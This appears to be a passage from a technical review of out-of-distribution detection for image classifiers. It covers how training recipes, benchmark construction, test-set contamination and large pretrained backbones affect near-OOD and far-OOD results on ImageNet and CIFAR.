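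To find the cause, Xiong and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet-200, adding one part of the new recipe at a time. Label smoothing and mixup caused most of the drop in near-OOD detection. Label smoothing trains the network to give the correct class about 90% confidence instead of 100%. Mixup blends two training images and their labels, and the recipe also uses a variant that pastes a patch of one image into another. With label smoothing and both kinds of mixup, near-OOD AUROC fell from 82.9% to 79.9%. Erasing random patches or changing the colours, which doesn't alter the labels, lowered AUROC by at most half a point.

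Both techniques lower the largest logits. These logits fell by a larger proportion for known images than for unknown ones, which brought the two groups closer together. An equal proportional drop would have been harmless because the ranking of the images would have stayed the same.

Xiong and colleagues then retrained only the last layer, without label smoothing or mixup. This raised the newer ResNet-50's near-OOD AUROC from 69.2% to 78.7%, two points above the old weights, and its accuracy was still 80.3%. Of five backbones with both old and new weights, three did better on near-OOD after this retraining than with their old weights, and two did worse. So the large drop came mainly from the last layer, and the results still support a weaker form of the claim that better classifiers are better OOD detectors.

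Changes to the last layer don't affect KNN. It scored 70.8% on near-OOD with the new ResNet-50, compared with 71.1% for the old one in OpenOOD's results. By this measure, raising accuracy by almost five points did not improve near-OOD detection.

### Fifty-six versions of ResNet-50

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested the claim on a larger scale. They ran 21 detectors on each of 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet in different ways. Because the architecture and the known data were fixed, only the training could explain differences between the networks. The eight OOD test sets included OpenOOD's near and far groups, along with digits, clothing and synthetic images.

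Averaged over all detectors, AUROC rose with accuracy up to the level of the original ResNet-50 and then declined slightly. The rank correlation was 0.38 below that level, −0.08 above it and 0.04 overall. Most of the networks in the lower range had trained on images altered to mislead them, which makes a network more robust but less accurate. The rise might reflect that kind of training rather than accuracy in general. Above the level of the original ResNet-50, accuracy is nearly useless for choosing between well-trained versions of this network, though a correlation of −0.08 is too small to show that higher accuracy does harm.

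Krumpl and colleagues also found a reason why accuracy helps some detectors more than others. They measured AUROC separately for known images that the network classified correctly and those it misclassified. GRAM, one of the 21 detectors, uses feature statistics from several layers.

| Detector | Correctly classified images against OOD | Misclassified images against OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.7% | 67.7% |
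| KNN | 89.1% | 84.0% |
| GRAM | 89.7% | 89.7% |

MSP often confuses a misclassified known image with an unknown one, because the network has low confidence in both. A more accurate network has fewer such images. Overall AUROC is the average of the two columns, weighted by the share of images in each, so raising accuracy from 76% to 81% would raise MSP's AUROC by

0.05 × (90.7 − 67.7) ≈ 1.2 points,

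even if the network got no better at recognizing unknown classes. For GRAM, it would add nothing. Part of the correlation that Vaze and colleagues found may therefore come from fewer mistakes on known images.

The combination of network and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either explained alone. When Krumpl and colleagues left out the near-OOD sets, this share rose to 33%, because all the detectors had performed poorly on near-OOD images. SCALE had the best average rank across the 56 networks, but its results varied widely, and its performance on the original ResNet-50 was close to its best. GRAM came second and was much more consistent.

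All of this evidence comes from one architecture, apart from a small check on ViTs. It doesn't rule out that a larger network or more training data would improve both accuracy and detection.

### Do these detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that the problem goes deeper than training recipes, because detectors built on an ordinary classifier don't measure whether an image comes from a different distribution. A distance score measures how far the image's features are from the training features, and an uncertainty score such as MSP measures how unsure the network is about which known label to assign. Either score can therefore miss an image from a new distribution or flag one from the training distribution.

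An image of a known class can produce high uncertainty. Many ImageNet photographs show several known objects, so dividing confidence among them is reasonable. When Li and colleagues used uncertainty scores to distinguish these photographs from ImageNet-OOD images, AUROC was only about 60%.

An unknown image can also produce low uncertainty, as the dog image did. In Li and colleagues' ImageNet example, the scores couldn't distinguish the "striped" class in Textures from known images. However, a striped image in Textures may show a zebra, which is a known class, so this example is weaker evidence than it seems.

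They also argue that the standard remedies don't change the question:

- Ensembles and Bayesian methods measure how much plausible networks disagree. With unlimited training data, the plausible networks would all agree, and this uncertainty would vanish, but unknown classes would still exist.
- An extra "unknown" output works only for things that resemble its training examples. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "unknown". It detected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice. They object to outlier exposure on similar grounds.
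- A generative model estimates p(x), the probability density of image x among the known data. But the probability that x is OOD depends on the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x), and p(x) alone doesn't determine that ratio.

An example with one number per image illustrates the last point. Suppose known images are centred on 0 and unknown ones on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model centred on 0 fits the known data perfectly, but under it an image at −2 is as unusual as one at 2. A model centred far below 0 detects the unknown images better, despite fitting the known data very badly, because under it higher values are always more unusual.

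There is a good reply to this argument, and it starts from the same ratio. Nobody knows p(x | OOD) in advance, so every detector needs some assumption about what unknown images look like. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that dividing by a stand-in for the OOD distribution is a principled method and more than a patch. Relative Mahalanobis distance does this in feature space. If p_k is the Gaussian for class k and p₀ is the background Gaussian, then

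log p_k(z) − log p₀(z) = ½ [MD₀(z) − MD_k(z)] + constant.

A high relative distance therefore means that the background model fits the image better than any known class does. This approximately answers the question Li and colleagues want detectors to address, but its accuracy depends on how well the background model stands in for unknown classes. They found that relative Mahalanobis distance gave their ViTs little or no improvement on ImageNet-OOD.

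Their own measurements also limit the argument. They agree that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection. With DINOv2, a very large ViT trained on unlabelled images, the oracle's shortfall on ImageNet-OOD shrank to a little over five points. Such a network's features evidently contain most of the information needed, though no existing detector came close to extracting all of it. A score can also be useful as an indirect measure of novelty.

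Li and colleagues are right that no scoring rule can make a narrow classifier detect every unknown class, as the example of dogs and cats proves. But they go too far in calling the whole approach misconceived, because how badly the proxy fails depends on what the network has learned, which can improve.

### Objects in unusual combinations

Dai, Chen and Yu (2026), in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis*, blame near-OOD errors partly on simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to rely on easy local cues and ignore the rest of the scene. Their detector, OCO, looks for unusual combinations of objects:

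1. A module called slot attention divides the image's features among several slots, each of which tends to cover one object or part.
2. A classifier assigns a known class to each slot. OCO stores the combinations that occur in the training images, such as two slots for "dog" and one for "cat".
3. For a test image, OCO checks whether all the slots agree, whether they form a combination seen in training, or whether the combination is new.
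4. Each case has its own confidence score. If all the slots agree, for example, OCO multiplies the confidence of the whole prediction by that of the most confident slot.

On ImageNet-200, 55% of the known test images showed a familiar combination of several classes, while 68% of iNaturalist images showed a new combination. SSB-hard images showed familiar combinations more often than iNaturalist images did, as one would expect if the parts of SSB-hard images resemble those of known classes.

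With ImageNet-1K as the known data, OCO beat OODD, a strong recent detector, across OpenOOD's near and far sets by 2.1 AUROC points on a ViT and 0.7 on DINOv2. The clearest near-OOD result comes from the full-spectrum test, where OCO with DINOv2 beat the next-best method on SSB-hard by 3.4 points.

It's less clear that OCO gets these gains by recognizing unknown classes. Dai and colleagues illustrate the method with a picture of a dog and a shark in the ocean, where "dog" is a known class and "shark" is not. OCO lowers the confidence from 52.9% to 20.8%, which they count as an improvement. But by the strict definition of Bitterwolf and colleagues, the picture is ID because it contains a dog, so a detector should accept it. Because SSB-hard is contaminated with ID images, a method could gain points there by wrongly rejecting known objects in odd surroundings. Testing OCO on the cleaned sample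 of SSB-hard would help settle this.

Co-occurrence also helps little when an image shows only one object. If a fur seal fills the frame and every slot predicts "sea lion", OCO must rely on the network's confidence, which is high for the same reason as before.

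## Detectors that react to the dataset instead of the class

Missing features can explain why near-OOD detection is hard, but they less easily explain why newer detectors improved much more on far-OOD images. The gap may also arise because most far-OOD images come from a different source than the known ones, and a detector can pick up that difference without recognizing any unknown class. *COOkeD* (2025), like OpenOOD's first version, defines near-OOD sets as having only semantic shift.

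The near-OOD sets in OpenOOD v1.5 don't quite fit that description, because more than half of NINCO's classes come from iNaturalist. If the source alone determined the difficulty, NINCO would be about as easy as the iNaturalist plants in the far-OOD group. SCALE did much better on the plants than on NINCO, so the change of source can't fully explain the difficulty. To measure how much it contributes, researchers need unknown classes from the same source as the known ones.

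### How ImageNet-OOD limits covariate shift

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, built such a test set from a cleaned version of ImageNet-21K, which shares its collection process with ImageNet-1K. They removed three groups of classes:

- The 1,000 known classes and all their broader and narrower terms. "Frozen dessert" has to go, for example, because ice cream is a known class.
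- Everything under "organism", where WordNet mixes biological and everyday categories. It has no link between "herbivore" and cattle, for example, although pictures of herbivores show cattle.
- Classes that the classifier may have had no reason to separate from a known one. If "dog" and "vehicle" were the only known classes, the network might as well have learned "animal" and "vehicle", and a cat would then be an unusual example of a known class. Yang and colleagues used WordNet to find the broadest categories that still keep the known classes apart, and treated those as known.

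The first two rules left 5,074 classes, and checking each against 1,000 known classes would have taken more than five million comparisons. The check was therefore limited to classes with the same WordNet parent, such as coffee maker and microwave, which left 13,831 pairs. The aim was to avoid pairs that people can't reliably tell apart in photographs, such as viola and violin. Choosing the classes took 20 hours, and a final check for mislabelled images took another six. The resulting dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

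ImageNet-OOD controls the source of its images well, but these rules exclude some of the hardest near-OOD classes. The set contains no animals or plants, so it has no fur seals or cat-faced spiders. The third rule would also exclude the dogs that Li and colleagues' network confused with cats.

### How much of the advantage over MSP remained

Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. The table gives the average AUROC for six of the detectors, including ASH-B, a variant of ASH. In the last column, the known images come from ImageNet-R, which shows known classes in forms such as paintings, toys and tattoos.

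| Detector | ImageNet against OpenImage-O | ImageNet against ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R against ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 48.0% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 40.4% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 38.9% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 35.9% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 46.2% |
| KNN | 76.0% | 59.3% | 36.9% |

ASH-B leads MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but trails it by 0.3 on ImageNet-OOD. ViM's 4.3-point lead over MSP also disappears on ImageNet-OOD, and the maximum logit's lead shrinks from 3.3 points to 0.7. None of the nine detectors beats MSP by as much as a point on ImageNet-OOD.

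All the values in the last column are below 50%, so every detector tends to rate a painting of a known object as more unusual than a photograph of an unknown one. MSP makes this mistake least often.

The shrinking leads don't prove that source was responsible, because OpenImage-O and ImageNet-OOD also contain different classes. The newer detectors may only be better at spotting classes that are less similar to the known ones. To test this, Yang and colleagues compared images at equal distances from the known data. They sorted the images in both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups by distance to the nearest ImageNet-1K image, measured with a separate network trained without labels on images from outside ImageNet.

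At similar distances, Energy, ViM and ReAct all flagged the restyled known classes more readily than the unknown ones. After adjusting for distance, the fitted AUROC for Energy was about nine points higher on ImageNet-R, but the difference for MSP was not statistically significant. The newer detectors seem to respond more to appearance, and this comparison is better evidence of that than the table, although it depends on how well one network's features measure visual similarity.

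For example, when Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, the classifier still labelled it correctly with 98% confidence, and MSP still scored it as more in-distribution than 95% of the ImageNet-OOD images. With ViM, that share fell from 99% for the original photograph to 62% for the zoomed one.

They also ran detectors on five ResNet-50 networks with random weights. An untrained network has no known classes, so a detector built on it should score about 50%. The detectors did so on ImageNet-OOD, but they rated blurred ImageNet photographs as unusual and noisy ones as especially ordinary. Some of the response to blur and noise therefore doesn't depend on anything the network learned. The 50% score also suggests that ImageNet-OOD has much the same low-level statistics as ImageNet, unlike the resized LSUN files, which detectors could pick out by their resizing artefacts.

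### Altered images of known classes

OpenOOD's full-spectrum test penalizes detectors that react to changes in appearance. Besides the 45,000 ordinary images of known classes, a detector must accept about 50,000 images of the same classes that look different: 10,000 from ImageNet-C, 30,000 from ImageNet-R and 10,000 from ImageNet-V2. With a ResNet-50, Zhang and colleagues found that this test lowered MSP's near-OOD AUROC from 76.02% to 60.79%, and most other detectors also lost more than ten points. MOS lost the least, falling from 72.85% to 66.17%.

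These scores mix ordinary and altered known images, but it is possible to separate them. AUROC is an average over pairs, so

full-spectrum AUROC = (45 × ordinary + 50 × altered) / 95,

which gives

altered = 1.9 × full-spectrum − 0.9 × ordinary.

For MSP on near-OOD, this is 1.9 × 60.79 − 0.9 × 76.02 = 47.1%. The table gives the same calculation for MOS, GradNorm and SHE. GradNorm uses the size of the network's gradients, and SHE compares an image's features with a stored pattern for the predicted class.

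| Detector | Near-OOD, ordinary test | Near-OOD, full-spectrum | Near-OOD against altered images only | Far-OOD against altered images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0% | 60.8% | 47.1% | 60.7% |
| GradNorm | 73.0% | 62.7% | 53.5% | 77.4% |
| SHE | 73.8% | 61.2% | 49.9% | 75.9% |
| MOS | 72.9% | 66.2% | 60.2% | – |

On near-OOD data, MSP, GradNorm and SHE perform close to chance at distinguishing images of unknown classes from altered images of known classes. But GradNorm and SHE rank a far-OOD image as more unusual than an altered known image about three times out of four. They couldn't do this if they flagged any change in appearance, because a cartoon or a badly blurred photograph looks less like an ordinary ImageNet picture than most far-OOD photographs do. Their far-OOD scores must therefore reflect something besides a change of style, though they could still reflect subtler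 differences between sources.

Zhang and colleagues link the result for MOS to its two levels of classes. A drawing of a spaniel may still look clearly like an animal when the network can't tell the breed. SHE did better than MOS on this test, reaching 69.7% on near-OOD with a network trained with AugMix, more than eight points above its result with ordinary training.

The test is hard partly because all the drawings and corrupted pictures are among the known images, so reacting to style always counts as a mistake. Noda and colleagues' full-spectrum ImageNet-X has altered images among both the known and the unknown images. Detectors lost only four to seven points on it, although about half of the known images were altered there too. Those detectors all used CLIP, which may cope better with changes of style, so the design probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

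ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R are also fairly artificial. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used photographs from ObjectNet as altered known images. These photographs show everyday objects from odd angles and in cluttered rooms, and most of the detectors tested got noticeably worse on them too.

### Should a detector accept an altered image?

Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for detectors to accept altered images of known classes. A person sorting pictures of dogs and cars wouldn't call a blurry dog something new. And if a system declines to answer whenever the detector flags an image, flagging blurry dogs wastes the classifier's ability to recognize them. Someone who uses a detector to collect examples of new classes would also have to sort through many useless pictures if it flagged altered images of known ones.

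Li and colleagues found that Outlier Exposure, which trains a network to be less confident on unfamiliar images, improved a ResNet-18's detection of most unknown classes but made it significantly less accurate on altered images of known classes.

*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that detectors should flag covariate shift because it can make a network's output unreliable. In OpenOOD's results, the ResNet-50 is 76.18% accurate on the ordinary known images and 54.35% accurate on the full-spectrum mixture. By the same calculation as before, its accuracy on the altered images is about 35%. A detector that accepted all the altered images, as the full-spectrum test requires, would let through wrong labels for about two thirds of them.

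Flagging every altered image would be too strict, since the classifier labels a third of them correctly. Failure detection avoids both problems by counting an image as ID only if the classifier labels it correctly. Under this definition, MSP beat the other eight detectors on all five dataset combinations Yang and colleagues tried. With ImageNet as the known data and ImageNet-OOD as the unknown data, it scored 86.9%, compared with 84.1% for the maximum logit and 82.5% for ViM.

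The maximum logit is slightly better than MSP at detecting new classes but worse at detecting failures, even though unknown classes count as OOD in both tasks. A breakdown of the known images explains the difference.

| Comparison | MSP | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified known images against unknown classes | 86.9% | 86.3% |
| Misclassified known images against unknown classes | 54.7% | 61.8% |
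| Correctly classified against misclassified known images | 86.4% | 77.7% |

The maximum logit scores higher on the standard test only because it accepts more of the known images that the classifier gets wrong. It is no better at separating unknown classes from images that the classifier gets right. An operator who wants to avoid wrong answers would be worse off with it.

Which definition is better depends on what happens after an image is flagged, but neither justifies rejecting an altered image that the classifier labels correctly. Detectors often reject such images. At a threshold that catches 75% of ImageNet-OOD images, MSP rejects 18% of correctly classified ImageNet photographs and 42% of correctly classified ImageNet-R pictures. ViM rejects 22% and 69%, respectively.

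### Gains that disappear on a new dataset

A detector can also become tied to one dataset when researchers fit it on OOD images. They normally check for overfitting by testing on other images from the same dataset. Lee and Kang (2026) point out in *Dataset identity, not novelty* that this test can't show whether the detector has learned to recognize unknown classes or only that dataset.

The experiment split each OOD dataset in half. The usual protocol fitted a detector on one half and tested it on the other. The hold-out protocol tested on the same images but fitted the detector on the other OOD datasets. The difference in AUROC between the two protocols, averaged over the datasets, is called the inflation.

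Their starting point is a score called VarRatio, which needs no OOD images at all:

S = log(smallest d_c) − log(variance of the d_c),

where d_c is the Mahalanobis distance to class c, after rescaling all feature vectors to the same length. An image that is close to one class and far from most others gets a low score, meaning ordinary. Lee and Kang then fitted increasingly flexible detectors on OpenOOD's test sets, using 11 ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-100 architectures. "Reported" is the AUROC under the usual protocol.

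| What the OOD images determine | ImageNet, reported | ImageNet, held out | CIFAR-100, reported | CIFAR-100, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 89.13% | 89.13% | 80.84% | 80.84% |
| One constant, chosen on OpenOOD's tuning source | 89.40% | 89.41% | 80.74% | 80.73% |
| One constant, chosen on the tested dataset | 89.91% | 89.39% | 82.28% | 80.75% |
| Weights for 13 summary scores | 92.09% | 90.15% | 85.23% | 80.42% |
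| Weights for all the features | 98.91% | 91.65% | 94.51% | 74.70% |

Under the usual protocol, the most flexible linear detector beats VarRatio by almost ten points on ImageNet, but its lead is only a quarter of that when the OOD images come from a dataset it wasn't fitted on. On CIFAR-100, the same change turns a 14-point gain into a six-point loss. The difference is even larger in FPR@95. On ImageNet, the detector accepts 5% of OOD images under the usual protocol, but 35% when they come from a new dataset.

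The number of adjustable weights is not the main cause. When Lee and Kang replaced the 13 weights with neural networks of up to 540,000 parameters that used the same 13 scores, the reported AUROC rose by about a point and the held-out AUROC hardly changed.

The inflation depends more on whether the detector can tell which known classes an image resembles. In one test, the detector received an image's distances to all the known classes, either in class order or sorted by size. Sorting keeps the same numbers but hides which class each one belongs to. It reduced the inflation from 8.3 to 3.1 points on ImageNet and from 16.8 to 6.8 on CIFAR-100. With the distances in class order, a detector could learn that images close to "daisy" and far from "truck" are usually OOD, which would work well on a set of plant photographs but fail on textures.

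For linear detectors, a short formula describes the loss. Let L be the distance between the average known image and the average image of the tested OOD dataset, adjusted for how much the features vary. Let θ be the angle between that direction and the direction in which the other OOD datasets lie. Then

loss in separation = L (1 − cos θ).

A separation of d gives an AUROC of Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If L is 2, a detector fitted on the tested dataset reaches an AUROC of 92%. On ImageNet, the average cosine was 0.91 for inputs that hide class identity, which would reduce the separation to 1.82 and the AUROC to 90%. Inputs that reveal class identity had an average cosine of 0.42, which would reduce the separation to 0.84 and the AUROC to 72%. Across 274 combinations of input and network, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured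 losses.

With weights for all the features, the inflation was 15.1 points on SSB-hard, 7.6 on NINCO and 3.8 on iNaturalist. SSB-hard comes from the same collection as ImageNet, so a detector can apparently learn to recognize a dataset from its mix of classes even when the source is the same. The gap between SSB-hard and the other sets may also be partly due to its size, since it supplies 56% of the OOD images and holding it out removes most of the fitting data. Scores on far-OOD sets such as iNaturalist are also so close to 100% that differences there look small.

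This problem probably doesn't explain the near-OOD and far-OOD results on OpenOOD's leaderboard. ReAct, ASH and KNN each have only one setting. Lee and Kang found that choosing one constant on OpenOOD's tuning source didn't inflate results, although they tested this with a different detector. The problem is a greater concern for methods such as MDSEns, which fits several weights to example OOD images.

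### "Unknown" classes that the network had trained on

A mistake in building a near-OOD set can also make a good detector look bad. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) investigated PRS, a detector that switches off parts of the network in turn and measures how an image's features change. Its AUROC on a collection of scanned documents was 32.6%, well below chance. The supposedly unknown class was "memo", but the network had been trained on memos, and the detector's reference examples of ordinary images included them. The detector therefore rated memos as more ordinary than new documents from the other known classes.

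Balachandran then removed the memos and retrained the network. The table shows AUROC before and after, averaged over five runs. The last row shows a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of known and OOD documents.

| Detector | Memos in the training data | Memos removed |
|---|---|---|
| PRS | 32.6% | 91.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 55.5% | 93.7% |
| KNN | 63.4% | 92.4% |
| Classifier trained with OOD labels | 100.0% | 98.5% |

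When the network has trained on memos, the labelled classifier separates them perfectly from other documents, because the network learned the difference in training. Balachandran based a test for leaks on the contrast between this classifier and two detectors, Mahalanobis distance and KNN. The test flags a possible leak if the classifier scores at least 95% while the better detector scores below 65%.

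On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the test detected 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and passed 31 of 32 clean settings. Both misses involved cats, which lay far enough from the other classes to look unusual even when the detector's own data included them. The false alarm came from a ResNet-50 with CIFAR-100 as the known data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, a pair that is hard without any leak. These 52 settings come from four trained networks, so the error rates are rough estimates. With ordinary features, the test detected the original memo leak in only two of five runs.

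Removing the suspect class from the detector's data, without retraining the network, gave a more reliable comparison. In all 20 leaked settings, the better detector's score rose to at least 81%, which no longer triggered the alarm.

Balachandran also checked 24 standard pairs of image datasets and flagged only the same CIFAR pair. Such leaks are therefore unlikely to explain low near-OOD scores on the usual CIFAR benchmarks. The audit didn't cover ImageNet.

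Even without leaks, detectors usually fell short of the labelled classifier, by two to ten points for most near-OOD classes and by 29 points for the hardest, a newsgroup about Mac hardware. An earlier version of the paper reported that this gap grows as the unknown classes get closer to the known ones, with a correlation of −0.79 between the gap and distance. Balachandran withdrew that claim because the measure of closeness was based on a detector's score, much like OpenOOD's grouping of its ImageNet sets. With an independent measure, the correlation was −0.04.

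The leak test doesn't check the test images for ID contamination, and one of the pairs that passed it is badly contaminated. STL-10 shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10, but its photographs come from a different source. On the two CIFAR-10 networks, the better of Mahalanobis distance and KNN still separated the two datasets with AUROCs of 77% and 80%. Even if the detector ranked every image of the one new class correctly, it would need an AUROC of about 74% on the nine shared classes to reach 77% overall, and it could only get that by reacting to the dataset.

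## Near-OOD scores with large pretrained models

If classifiers miss near-OOD images because they never had to learn the relevant features, pretraining them on many more classes should help. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, took ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-100. With Mahalanobis distance as the score, the best of these networks detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 96.2%, compared with about 85% for the best earlier result.

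### What pretraining changed on the CIFAR pair

All the networks in the table trained on ImageNet-21K first, then on CIFAR-100. The last two columns give AUROC against CIFAR-10.

| Backbone | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | MSP | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network (BiT R50x1) | 87.0% | 81.2% | 81.7% |
| Larger residual network (BiT R101x3) | 91.6% | 83.7% | 90.1% |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.4% | 90.2% | 95.3% |
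| ViT | 91.0% | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| ViT, further training stopped early | 88.7% | 88.8% | 93.1% |
| ViT, pretrained without labels | 89.0% | 81.3% | 88.8% |
| ViT on top of a ResNet-50 | 91.7% | 92.1% | 96.2% |

The pretraining data can't explain all of the improvement, because the smaller residual network was pretrained on the same data and scored below the previous record. The larger residual network classifies CIFAR-100 slightly better than the plain ViT but scores five points lower at detection with Mahalanobis distance. Architecture evidently matters too, though the networks also differ in size and training recipe.

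Fort and colleagues tested how much labels in pretraining help by comparing a ViT pretrained with labels to one pretrained without them. They stopped fine-tuning the first model early so that both had about the same accuracy. Labels raised the near-OOD score by about four points with Mahalanobis distance and nearly eight with MSP.

ImageNet-21K contains labelled photographs of cats, trucks and the other CIFAR-10 classes, so these classes were absent only from the last stage of training. The result is still not trivial, because the best detector in the 2023 NINCO tests also had this pretraining and missed nearly all the fur seals.

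Fort and colleagues also sorted CIFAR images themselves to estimate how well people do, and reached an AUROC of about 96%. They made the task easier by looking for the ten CIFAR-10 classes instead of memorizing all 100 known ones. This is a rough estimate from a few people, but it suggests that this dataset pair can measure little further progress.

### Dividing features by their length

On ImageNet-1K, the benefit of pretraining depended heavily on the network. With Mahalanobis distance, a ViT that was 84.5% accurate had an FPR@95 of 31.3% on NINCO. SwinV2-B, another transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, was 87.1% accurate but had an FPR@95 of 58.2%.

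Müller and Hein traced the difference to the length of the feature vectors. Mahalanobis distance assumes that the features of each class form a bell-shaped cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. With about a thousand features, this would make the vectors within a class nearly equal in length. SwinV2's vectors vary much more in length, both within and between classes. As a result, the distance tends to increase with vector length, whether or not the image shows a known class.

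To demonstrate this, they rescaled the features of the NINCO images but not those of the known images. The detector caught every OOD image when they doubled the features' length and accepted every one when they halved it. It even accepted a vector of zeros, which contains no information about the image.

Their fix, Mahalanobis++, divides each feature vector by its length,

φ̂(x) = φ(x) / ‖φ(x)‖,

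before computing the class averages and the covariance matrix. Test images get the same treatment.

Suppose two known classes have average features of (6, 0) and (0, 6), and the shared variance is 5 in both directions. Dividing by the variance moves the class averages to about (1, 0) and (0, 1).

| Image | Features | Mahalanobis distance | Features after division | Squared gap to nearest class average |
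|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | (12, 0) | 6² / 5 = 7.2 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Unknown | (1, 1) | (5² + 1²) / 5 = 5.2 | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.29² + 0.71² = 0.59 |

The ordinary distance ranks the known image as more unusual only because its vector is long. Dividing by the length leaves only the direction, which separates the two images here. The division would make detection worse on a network where the length itself helped to identify unknown images.

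Müller and Hein tested 44 ImageNet classifiers. The table gives FPR@95 on NINCO for some of them.

| Backbone | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 58.2% | 31.3% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 34.6% | 18.4% |
| EVA02-L | 22.2% | 18.6% |
| ViT-B, "augreg" training | 31.3% | 35.7% |
| ViT-B, same pretraining, different final training | 69.8% | 45.9% |
| Average of all 44 | 53.8% | 42.9% |

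On OpenOOD's near-OOD group, the average error fell from 62.5% to 52.9%. This 9.6-point drop is larger than the 6.1-point drop on the far-OOD group, but the far-OOD error fell by a larger proportion because it started at only about 29%.

The two ViT-B rows show that the earlier results depended heavily on the details of training. Both networks started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the final training on ImageNet-1K, including the learning rate and the image alterations, yet their errors with ordinary Mahalanobis distance differ by 38 points. The "augreg" recipe, a tuned combination of image alterations and regularization, happens to produce vectors of nearly equal length, so dividing by the length is unnecessary and makes the results slightly worse.

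The division also fixed the failures on black, white and noisy images, which tend to produce short vectors. SwinV2 failed 10 of NINCO's 17 synthetic tests with Mahalanobis distance and none with Mahalanobis++.

SSB-hard was less responsive. Mahalanobis++ lowered SwinV2's error there from 81.4% to 62.0%, but the simpler energy score already had 47.8%.

De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Trajectories Matters*, add evidence from earlier layers. They train a small network, using only known images, to predict an image's features at each layer from those at the layer before. A large prediction error marks an image as unusual, and they add this error, with a fixed weight, to the Mahalanobis++ score. Across 38 backbones, the addition reduced FPR@95 in every CIFAR test, but in only 28 cases on ImageNet-200 and 27 on ImageNet-1K. The method remained weak on the hardest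 near-OOD sets for ImageNet.

### The older ImageNet sets in 2026

By September 2026, the best pretrained classifiers had closed much of the gap to a perfect score on the older near-OOD sets. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight backbones with 21 detectors each. The table gives the best detector's AUROC for each backbone and test set. DINOv3-7B is a very large ViT pretrained without labels, and only its last layer was trained on ImageNet-1K.

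| Test set | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | DINOv3-7B | EVA02-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO | 86.5% | 95.6% | 96.0% | 96.7% |
| ImageNet-O | 79.5% | 93.6% | 92.6% | 95.8% |
| SSB-hard | 78.3% | 87.8% | 85.5% | 92.7% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 85.6% | 93.3% | 90.0% | 96.2% |
| iNaturalist plants | 93.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| OpenImage-O | 91.9% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 98.8% |
| Textures | 91.2% | 94.0% | 94.5% | 94.1% |

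These sets can be grouped roughly as in OpenOOD v1.5, with NINCO and SSB-hard as near-OOD and the last three rows as far-OOD. ResNet-50 then averages 82.4% on near-OOD and 92.3% on far-OOD, a gap of about ten points. EVA02-L averages 94.7% and 97.6%, a gap of about three points. Textures is even harder than NINCO for EVA02-L, probably because of ID contamination, since the model's AUROC on the cleaned sample of Textures is 98.3%.

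These figures overstate how well the detectors would do in practice, since nobody can pick the best of 21 before seeing the test results. EVA02-L's best score came from Mahalanobis++ on NINCO and ImageNet-O, from ViM on SSB-hard, and from NECO, which also uses the features, on ImageNet-OOD. The averages that Müller and Hein published for this backbone imply an FPR@95 on SSB-hard of about 35% for ViM, 39% for Mahalanobis++ and 48% for MSP. Choosing Mahalanobis++ instead of ViM would therefore raise the false positive rate by about four points, and choosing MSP would raise it by about 13.

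A more serious problem is that EVA02-L was pretrained on labels from ImageNet-21K, the source of SSB-hard and ImageNet-O. The backbone has therefore probably trained on many of the test images, labeled with the classes the benchmark treats as unknown.

DINOv3-7B comes within a point of EVA02-L on NINCO but is seven points behind on SSB-hard. Of the seven pretrained backbones, the two pretrained without labels, including DINOv3-7B, have the lowest AUROC on SSB-hard. One would expect this if training on the test classes raised the other models' scores. But labels may also teach a network finer distinctions in general, and DINOv3-7B may score lower because its backbone wasn't fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. DINOv3-7B still beats ResNet-50 by seven points on SSB-hard, so training on the test classes can't fully explain the pretrained models' advantage.

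### Fi-ImageNet-1k: unknown classes inside ImageNet

ImageNet's validation set contains OOD images because people mislabelled some of its photographs. One labelled "electric ray" shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish. A recent project, ReImageNet, relabelled all 50,000 validation images and assigned none of the 1,000 classes to 2,597 of them. Rozumnyi and colleagues reviewed these and kept 655 as a new near-OOD set, Fi-ImageNet-1k.

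They checked each image as follows:

1. Two annotators who know the 1,000 classes judge the image separately. They see its original label, a description by the language model GPT-5.4 and the results of a reverse image search. They also see the known classes that look most similar to an image-text model, and those that people often confuse with the original label.
2. To call the image OOD, an annotator must find no known object anywhere in it and must name what it does show.
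3. If the two annotators agree, their verdict stands. Otherwise a third joins them, and they drop the image unless all three reach agreement.

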